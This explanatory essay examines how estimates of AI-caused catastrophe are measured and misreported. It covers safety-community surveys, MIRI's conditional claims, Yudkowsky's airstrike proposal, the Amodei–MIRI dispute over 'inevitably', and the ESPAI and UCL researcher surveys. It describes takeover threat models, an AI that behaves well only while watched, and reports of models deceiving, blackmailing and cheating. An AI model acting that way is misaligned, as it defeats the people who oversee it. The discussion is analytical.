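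Second, the question doesn't mention AI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, given the event, but one said that most of their probability came from other effects of technological advance, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore not quite a p(doom), which counts only catastrophes that AI causes.

The organisers also asked where the community should put more or less effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship, scored +0.78. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, slightly favouring less effort. People who thought such a takeover nearly certain would be unlikely to answer that way, unless they also thought it hopeless to resist. But this is weak evidence, because the result came almost entirely from people who expected human-level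 AI after 2032, and one critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted more of everything, while others may have been dividing a fixed budget.

The same critic's more basic complaint was that the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of institutions, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk, and had pointed them to memos that argued for some of the answers. One of the survey's authors accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people of a certain outlook, but said that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before they saw the full agenda.

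Another critic named five schools of thought that a fair sample would include: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning, researchers who study social and political risks, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented. More people from MIRI and the pause campaign would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it, so it is hard to say whether a fairer sample would have had a higher or lower median. The attendees are surely more worried than AI researchers in general, since people who think a risk is tiny seldom choose to work on it.

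### Five people from MIRI

An older survey shows where the high risk estimates come from. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) surveyed roughly 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He contacted MIRI's researchers and people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked five organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, to pass the survey on.

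Respondents estimated how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of each of two causes. For the first, too little technical safety research, the median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%, with individual answers ranging from 1.9% to 98%. For the second, AI systems not doing what the people who deployed them intended, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

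These medians are similar to the one from 2026, but they shouldn't be read as a trend, because a future can be drastically worse than it might have been without anyone dying. One respondent pointed out that the wording covers both a destroyed world and a wonderful one that could have been even better, and answered 20% as a compromise. Another gave 50% for the second question but said a narrower reading would lower it to about 15%. The first question also used a demanding comparison, a world in which ten thousand top researchers had worked on safety for the equivalent of 200 years.

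Of the respondents, 27 named the organisation they worked for, and five of those named MIRI.

| Respondents who named an employer | First question, mean | First question, median | Second question, mean | Second question, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Elsewhere (22 people) | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |

On the first question, the mean for the two groups together is (5 × 70 + 22 × 19) ÷ 27, or about 28%, so five people raised the average by about nine percentage points. Their answers are also weak evidence about MIRI as a whole. Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people there, and some of the others may have replied without naming an employer or not replied at all.

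Some people who knew the field well misjudged what its members thought. In 2017 Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster like the one in his first question above 10%. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description (58%) did so. He thought views had partly shifted since 2017, but also took the result as a reason to doubt his original estimate. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed too low, predicting before the results came out that the median answer to the first question would be 6%, less than a third of the true figure.

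Respondents may also give answers that differ from their real views. Bensinger warned that people who knew his own views might have skewed their answers towards them. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Existential risk from AI survey results* described pressure in the other direction. In a similar survey in 2020, the commenter had felt uneasy about answering 65% to questions that reputable colleagues would probably answer with 10%, for fear of making the community look weird. The commenter answered honestly anyway, but other respondents may have given lower figures than they believed.

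### How one group's view came to stand for the field's

MIRI started more than a decade before most safety organisations, and Yudkowsky wrote constantly and in public. His 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for a halt to large AI training runs. The magazine's author note described him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". That description is fair, but a reader who had never heard of alignment research would have encountered only one researcher's extreme conclusion, and a founder doesn't necessarily speak for the people who came later.

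Critics of the field also need a specific argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to reply to people who say the company's work will destroy the world. They told readers that they had found "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", so they chose Yudkowsky as its central figure and answered his book with Soares as the closest thing to a canonical case. But a reader who remembers only the rebuttal may well conclude that the field's case for concern has failed, when Barnett and colleagues had examined its most pessimistic version.

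Bensinger noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities of catastrophe left many more substantive comments than the others did, and he couldn't explain why. They may have felt more urgency or more need to justify their estimates. Reading the comments would therefore have given a more pessimistic impression of the field than reading the median estimates.

News coverage has a similar bias, because "everyone will die" makes a better headline than "14 to 50%". *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) names Yudkowsky and Soares in its first sentence, but someone who saw only the headline couldn't tell that "researchers" meant two people.

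Amodei's account is harsher. He says some of "the least sensible voices" became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and set off a political backlash. Mowshowitz replies that the backlash came mainly from a coordinated effort by economic and political interests. Neither offers data on why public opinion turned, but their accounts are compatible, and under either one the public would have heard more from the extremes than from the median.

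MIRI has not claimed to speak for everyone, at least in its more careful writing. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, presents its main prediction as "the current view of MIRI's research scientists" and its main probability as one that "MIRI's research leadership" would give. It also cites a public statement, signed by many prominent scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement gives no probability, but a hurried reader could easily attribute MIRI's number to the people who signed it.

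### What the near-certain school claims

In its central sentence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if someone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like today's understanding of AI. The national-security website Lawfare quotes the sentence in full.

Yudkowsky had explained his conditions at greater length in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In a preliminary remark, numbered −1, he denied that alignment was impossible. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks the problem is lethal because researchers don't have that textbook and must succeed on the "first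 critical try", since a failure would leave nobody to try again.

In point −2 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that did one vital job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was not asking for proof of safety or a perfect match with human values. He thought present techniques could not meet even that standard, and that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from "roughly certain to kill everybody" to anything better.

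MIRI's argument in *The Problem* has four steps. First, AI will not stop at the human level, just as the Go program AlphaGo Zero took only three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human. Second, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals persistently, much as the chess program Stockfish changes its plans when an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. Third, the goals will very likely be wrong, because developers have no method for putting a particular goal inside an AI system or checking that it is there. Fourth, people will be in the way of those goals, as in the familiar paperclip example.

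Barnett and colleagues criticize the idea of a single try for assuming a sharp line between a time when AI is too weak to do harm and a time when it is too strong to resist. They expect a long period in between, when AI would be like Microsoft, hard for anyone to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that period, developers could find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when language models became much better at following instructions.

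Yudkowsky had answered this three years earlier in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that some problems won't show up in weaker systems at all. One is an AI that behaves well because it has worked out that its developers are watching. Fixing the faults that appear earlier would then give little assurance about the ones that appear last. Barnett and colleagues reply to such arguments that a theory is impossible to refute if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about systems people can test. That is a weakness, though it would not make the theory false.

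A rough calculation shows how people who agree about the difficulty of each problem can still disagree about the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose researchers have an independent 80% chance of solving each of ten problems in time, and failing at any one is fatal. Their chance of solving all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the probability of catastrophe is about 89%. Suppose instead that catastrophe requires four independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80%. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who reads *AGI Ruin* as a list of problems that could each be fatal will tend to reason in the first way, and someone who counts the assumptions behind MIRI's four steps will tend to reason in the second.

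The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude", according to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website. The page compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would stop to mention it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, still consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

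Researchers outside MIRI make conditional claims too. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment". He added that most people "could" die if they lose control.

| Source | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* (2022) | People use the techniques they actually have, with one try | An AI "roughly certain to kill everybody" |
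| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding | Everyone dies |
| MIRI (2025) | Governments make no aggressive policy response soon | Extinction, with a probability "upward of 90%" |
| Christiano, quoted by Axios (2026) | People build superintelligence without more robust alignment | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die |

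The book's claim assumes that someone builds superintelligence, whereas MIRI's 90% assumes only that governments don't intervene. To reach 90%, MIRI's leaders must think it very likely both that someone will then build superintelligence and that it will kill everyone.

### How the condition gets lost

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, says Yudkowsky and Soares believe research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and these machines will inevitably kill everyone". The first half of that claim contradicts their book's purpose. The review later describes the measures they propose to stop anyone from building such machines, including a ban on owning more than eight advanced AI chips without oversight. They would not propose these measures if they thought superintelligence was inevitable. The second half omits their condition that the machines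 be built with present methods, which makes them appear to think superintelligence would be fatal however people built it.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as claiming that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. This summary omits a condition, which a *Book Review* on LessWrong restores in square brackets, that the superintelligence is built "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". That reviewer would also add "probably". The Truthdig critic says that "the conclusion is in the title", which is true and helps to explain the mistake, because the title omits the condition too. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a title that people would remember, and they can't reasonably expect everyone who repeats it to supply the condition.

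Other critics and reporters have kept the condition. Albergotti, reporting for Semafor, describes what the authors expect "if these firms continue along their current path". Barnett and colleagues, who compare the book to theology, still describe its thesis as a claim about AIs trained by methods resembling today's. Albergotti's report is short and the essay by Barnett and colleagues is very unfriendly, so a writer can't easily blame lack of space or sympathy for leaving the condition out.

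There is a better excuse for people who formed their impression before 2025. A conditional claim turns into a plain forecast if its author also expects the condition to come true. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if people build superintelligence with present methods. If they see an even chance that people will do so, the overall risk from that source is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. If they are 95% sure that people will do so, it is about 90%. (The figures are invented.)

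Yudkowsky seems to have been in the second position in 2022 and 2023. In point 4 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He thought that restraint by every powerful group would only delay the outcome, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. The Truthdig critic recalls that in the same year he half-jokingly advised people to "die with dignity". After the TIME article came out, he wrote on Twitter that he did not expect anyone to adopt its proposals: "I expect that we all die." Reports in 2023 that Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certainly doomed were therefore correct.

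By 2025 MIRI was putting more emphasis on how catastrophe could be avoided. *The Problem* lists among its opening key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. It isn't clear that anyone at MIRI had become more optimistic about politics, since one can believe governments could prevent a catastrophe without expecting them to. But writers describing MIRI's published claim should use the later texts, and should identify Yudkowsky's 2023 expectations as his own and give the date.

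### Whether Yudkowsky called for nuclear strikes

The TIME article led to a separate, more serious charge. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* (2023) says that Yudkowsky wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". It also describes him as saying that the great powers should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange.

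Yudkowsky's article called for the moratorium to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies. To enforce it, he wanted countries to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of them, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

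The article therefore proposes an airstrike on a datacentre, not a nuclear strike. In the passage about nuclear war, the allies accept a risk that the other side will retaliate. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading soon afterwards on Twitter, where he wrote that countries should be prepared to strike the datacentre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, and that the taboo against using such weapons first still made sense to him.

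Vice's headline is closer to Yudkowsky's article than Vice's opening paragraphs are. Yudkowsky thinks that developing advanced AI in present conditions leads to extinction. If he ranks preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war, he would choose the war if he had to. The headline omits that he was describing war as a risk he thought worth running, and that he neither expected nor wanted it. Vice also argued that an airstrike on a datacentre in China or the United States would start a war in any case. That objection is reasonable and doesn't depend on misquoting him, because someone who proposes only a conventional strike can still be badly wrong about its consequences.

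Yudkowsky's defenders can also make the proposal sound milder than it was. Most arms-control treaties bind only the countries that sign them, but his would have threatened countries outside the agreement too, which he admitted would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. He insisted that his meaning was clear from any plain reading, but the LessWrong user who reposted his explanation doubted this, because some of the forum's own readers seemed to have arrived at the nuclear reading by themselves. His wording put "nuclear exchange" next to "willing", which is easy to misread when reading quickly.

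Two years later, critics of the book got the enforcement plan right. The Reason reviewer wrote that the proposed coalition would use "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" even at the risk of nuclear war, and the Truthdig critic described military action that "risks" killing billions. But both articles left out the condition about present methods.

### The argument over "inevitably"

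In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described two opposite views of whether a powerful AI would turn against people. The first is that it can't happen, because companies train AI systems to do as they are told. He rejected this view because developers have already seen AI models deceive, blackmail and cheat. The second, which he attributed to "many who adopt the doomerism" he had criticised earlier in the essay, is that training powerful AI systems "will inevitably lead them to seek power or deceive humans".

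As Amodei understood the argument, a company trains a model on many different tasks, from writing an app to designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general. When the model is used in the real world, it seeks power there too, at people's expense. Amodei objected that this treats a vague argument about incentives as "definitive proof". In his experience, neat stories about how AI will behave often turn out to be wrong.

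The complaints that followed are also easy to misreport. MIRI's public reply and Mowshowitz's most direct charge of a strawman were about Amodei's sentence on the single narrow goal, not the sentence containing "inevitably". Stewart's charge of strawmanning was about how the essay treated critics in general.

A critic could still object to the word "inevitably" and cite good texts in support. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he was not demanding "absolute certainty" of safety and that nothing he described was impossible to solve in principle. MIRI's *The Problem* says that superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue goals and "very likely" to pursue the wrong ones. The figure MIRI's leaders give, upward of 90%, leaves some chance of survival, and the book's website explicitly disclaims certainty. Amodei also calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, which is a strange description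 of people campaigning to prevent that doom. It fits Yudkowsky's despair in 2023 better than the book.

But "inevitably" has some basis in what some of these authors have written. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, "no matter how it was trained". That is as strong as Amodei's version and seems to go beyond the condition about current techniques, although they may have meant only the present kind of training. Mowshowitz, while criticising Amodei, wrote that it was "completely inevitable as a default" that some AIs would become misaligned and more dangerous because of it. Readers could also understandably conclude from the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the two consider the result inevitable.

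The word also covers more than one claim, as a LessWrong discussion of the essay showed. One of Amodei's critics argued that an AI without any tendency to seek power would be too weak for the work people want from it, and that even if someone did build a capable and restrained one, somebody else could build a stronger one that did seek power. Another participant defended Amodei, replying that an AI may understand that power would help it and still not pursue it. A programming system asked for code could recognise that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing, then simply write the code, much as a person can find an argument sound and remain unmoved by it. The defender, like Amodei, was talking about what training does to a single system. The critic's second point concerns a world with many developers, and it could hold even if power-seeking were not inevitable in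 any particular system.

Amodei could have avoided the problem by naming an author and writing "very probably" instead of "inevitably". The disagreement would remain, because he denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He thinks humanity's odds are good if "we act decisively and carefully", while MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments fail to act aggressively. These estimates assume different conditions, so by themselves they don't show how much the two sides disagree about the same future.

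## What AI researchers in general believe, and how the numbers were distorted

Most AI researchers don't work on alignment, and they seem to be less worried than the people who lead work on existential risk, whose median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 25%. In the best-known surveys of the wider profession, the median is 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Two statistics often repeated in headlines distort the results of real surveys. One is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, and the other is that only 3% of them worry about it.

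### The questions behind "half of AI researchers"

The research group AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the organisers contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They received 738 replies, some incomplete, a response rate of 17%. In the questionnaire's introduction, AI Impacts acknowledged that many of the questions were very uncertain and asked people for their "current best guesses".

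One question was about the overall impact of AI. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

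AI Impacts also asked two random subsets of the respondents different questions about extinction. It asked one group for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median of the 149 answers was 5%. It asked the other group for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would have the same result, and the median of the 162 answers was 10%.

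The technology critic Tristan Harris made the 10% figure the main argument of a popular talk in 2023. That May, the technology writer Mathias Sundin collected several versions of the claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. He quoted Harris's website as saying that half of AI researchers believe there is "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because of their inability to control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in TIME that half of AI researchers "give AI at least a 10% chance of causing ...". The historian Yuval Noah Harari told readers of The New York Times that more than 700 top academics had answered the question. The survey was widely cited, and five of the ten notable citations that AI Impacts lists are in The New York Times.

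Harris mentioned the loss of control, but he described half of 162 respondents as half of all AI researchers and left out disempowerment. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, so his sentence matches the version of the question without it, which had a median answer of 5%. Harari gave the number of replies to the whole survey, which was more than four times the number of people who answered the loss-of-control question.

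Tegmark may instead have been thinking of the overall-impact question, which 559 people answered and for which the figure was 48%, close enough to half. If so, his sentence still omits that respondents were told to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist. An "extremely bad" outcome also need not mean extinction, which the questionnaire gave only as an example.

### Why 10% was the odd figure

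The loss-of-control version describes one way for the catastrophe in the plain version to happen, so it can't be the more probable of the two. AI Impacts pointed this out next to the 10% figure when it published the results on 3 August 2022, months before the claim spread. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* called the 10% "weirdly more" than the 5%. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people had answered the two versions. It also mentioned the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a story more probable when its details fit what they already imagine.

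The two groups probably disagreed less than their medians suggest. In 2023 AI Impacts asked both questions again, and the medians were again 5% and 10%. But 47% of the people who answered the plain version gave 10% or more, as did 51% of those who answered the loss-of-control version. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so when slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, the median can drop straight to 5%. A gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance in groups of that size.

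### A fact-check that went too far

Sundin argued that the question behind the claim had a response rate of only 4%. He divided the 162 people who answered it by the 4,271 whom AI Impacts had contacted. But most of the 738 respondents never saw the loss-of-control version, because AI Impacts showed it to a random subset to keep the survey short. His figure therefore counts people who were never asked the question as if they had declined to answer it.

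Using a random subset makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it towards any opinion. If half of 162 randomly chosen respondents give 10% or more, the share among all respondents is probably within about eight percentage points of a half. With 738 answers, the margin would be about four points. A critic should have cited the 83% of researchers who never replied, because neither margin accounts for them.

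The fact-check's summary also contains a doubtful statistic, that twice as many respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one. According to the article, 110 of the 559 people who answered the overall-impact question gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely good outcome, and 50 gave at least that much to an extremely bad one. At least 399 did neither, so the two-to-one ratio leaves out most respondents, who spread their probabilities more widely.

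Sundin was right about the wording, though, and right that authors at two machine-learning conferences are only some of the world's AI researchers. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check of the claim.

### The larger survey of 2023

The next ESPAI was nearly four times as large. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered each person $50 or an equivalent reward and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. In October 2023 they received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They also added a third version of the extinction question, limited to the next 100 years.

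| Question | Replies, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Replies, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Share giving 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact is "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control causes extinction or similar | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

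Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad, so "half of AI researchers" is at the top of the range but not absurd. Grace and colleagues make a small slip in one passage, where they write "greater than 10%" although the rest of the paper says at least 10%. If 51% of respondents had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.

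News coverage of the 2023 survey produced a new version of the claim. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents the median of several thousand very different guesses as a joint finding. The article begins by giving a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the survey's question about losing control of AI had a median answer of 10%.

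Most respondents were more hopeful than either headline suggests. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

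Results from the 2024 survey would show whether these views have changed. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not seem to have published them since. The most recent published ESPAI figures therefore date from October 2023.

### What the critics said

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathered the main objections in January 2024. Its headline states as fact that the survey was biased towards alarm, while its subheading says only that this "may" be true.

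Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that AI Impacts should have been supporting careful analysis of each risk instead of asking how much people should worry. He also objected that some questions told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, an assumption not every researcher accepts.

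This last objection is fair for the overall-impact question, because someone who thinks such machines are impossible can't say so in the answer. It doesn't apply to the three questions about extinction, which mention only future AI. Their medians were the same or higher, so the assumption can't have produced the 5%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. A respondent might have been thinking of a runaway superintelligence or of a virus that terrorists had designed with a chatbot's help, and the answer would look the same. Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment, and that calling the whole figure a risk of extinction can mislead.

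Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not to be confused with Melanie Mitchell), was invited to take the AI Impacts survey but didn't reply. She objected that it had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer than junior ones. Grace and colleagues did find that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person they contacted. But about 59% of the highly cited authors who took part gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, the figure was 48%.

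Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, some of whom have also supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. These ties are a good reason to examine how the organisers chose the questions, though they don't show what is wrong with any particular question.

### Grace's replies

Grace answered most of these criticisms in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her most interesting evidence addresses the suspicion that people who already feared AI were more willing to take part. The 2023 questionnaire asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The result therefore can't be due to a group of respondents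 who already feared AI. The median was 9% among people who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", according to Grace and colleagues, but people may also think more about a subject because it worries them.

Someone who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines may have no settled estimate to report, and 5% is an easy number to choose for something that seems unlikely but possible. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that most machine-learning researchers have no state of mind that a probability of AI catastrophe would represent well, although they will give a number when surveyed. If so, the 5% shows that few researchers rule catastrophe out, but it is a poor measure of how likely they think it is.

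Grace also argued that people had not abandoned the survey in protest, noting that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. That is good evidence about the 2023 survey, but Harris and Tegmark cited the 2022 one, which only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished.

Some people may also have left after reading the questions, as Dietterich did. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey without answering anything. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, including them would lower the share of people giving it 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median would be just under 5%. Even under this deliberately harsh assumption, the researchers would be far from dismissing the risk.

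Roughly 15,000 others never opened the survey, and no calculation can recover their opinions. The best available check is to compare the people who replied with those who didn't, which Grace and colleagues did using public information. They found that women and people in industry were noticeably less likely to reply. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so the shortfall would have made the overall result slightly less alarming. For the 2024 survey, the organisers invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't replied. Only 12 people did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

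### How the wording changes the answers

The same survey also produced inconsistent answers on less emotive subjects. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should be close. In 2023 the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made people think of obstacles.

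Even the way the question was asked changed the forecasts. Respondents put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away when given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when given a year and asked for the probability.

The most dramatic example comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace describes in both her paper and her replies to critics. The participants were college graduates, not AI researchers. Some of them saw examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A millionfold drop would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

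Asking for odds may not have been the whole cause, because these participants also saw the examples. The examples could have reminded them how small a probability can be, or suggested that a tiny answer was appropriate. The result still raises the possibility that people sometimes answer "5%" just because it is the smallest number that comes to mind.

Grace doubts that this explains AI researchers' answers. She argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hardly a rough way of writing a tiny probability. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody else has found the effect, and that it is unclear which format gives the more reliable answer. Her arguments make it unlikely that the researchers' real median is one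 in a million, but a smaller effect is still possible. Nobody seems to have tried the odds format on a large sample of AI researchers.

Other surveys have produced different figures because their questions differed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI causing extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 0.38%. That question covered only literal extinction and had a time limit. In another 2022 survey, 36% of researchers who work on language agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Journalists could therefore choose either a reassuring or a frightening figure and still quote it accurately.

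### How "only 3%" began

A team at University College London (UCL) tried to avoid these problems by not asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers to predict extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides the variety of their concerns. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered it.

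The researchers then sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, or roughly 126 people.

The claim changed a little each time someone summarised it. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, announced the result before the paper came out, in a post titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The title's answer is "Our survey suggests not". In the post itself, Karanam is more careful, specifying that 3% were *most* worried about existential risk and warning that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". By April 2026, the small website Intelligibberish had dropped the "most" in *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

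The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. An example in that category is a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests", which might or might not lead to an existential catastrophe. One answer could belong to both categories, so together they account for between 4.0% and 7.4% of respondents.

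Three smaller categories include some related answers. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which would count as a catastrophe in the ESPAI questions but was put in a separate category (1.0%). Another wrote that artificial general intelligence was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team put under safety (1.6%). The third category was advanced AI (2.0%). All five categories total at most 12%, and many of those answers may have had nothing to do with extinction.

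The team did combine some categories on the other side, reporting that nearly 25% of respondents mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Combining the related categories on both sides narrows the gap, but about twice as many people still chose a worry about how people use AI. The paper's main finding therefore still holds. When researchers can name only one worry, most don't choose a machine that escapes human control.

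### Two response rates for one survey

O'Donovan and colleagues give their survey's response rate as 7.6%, but Grace, in her replies to critics of her own survey, gives theirs as 4%. Both figures are based on the same invitations, which went to 99,516 people with papers in an online repository.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
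| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the question about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The UCL team counted everyone who started the survey, while Grace counted only those in the final analysis. About 20% of the completed surveys are missing from that analysis, which the team limited to respondents who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. Both figures are accurate, but the comparison with ESPAI's 15% depends on the stage at which respondents are counted. As a share of all the addresses contacted, completed surveys came to 5.3% for the UCL study and about 13% for the 2023 ESPAI.

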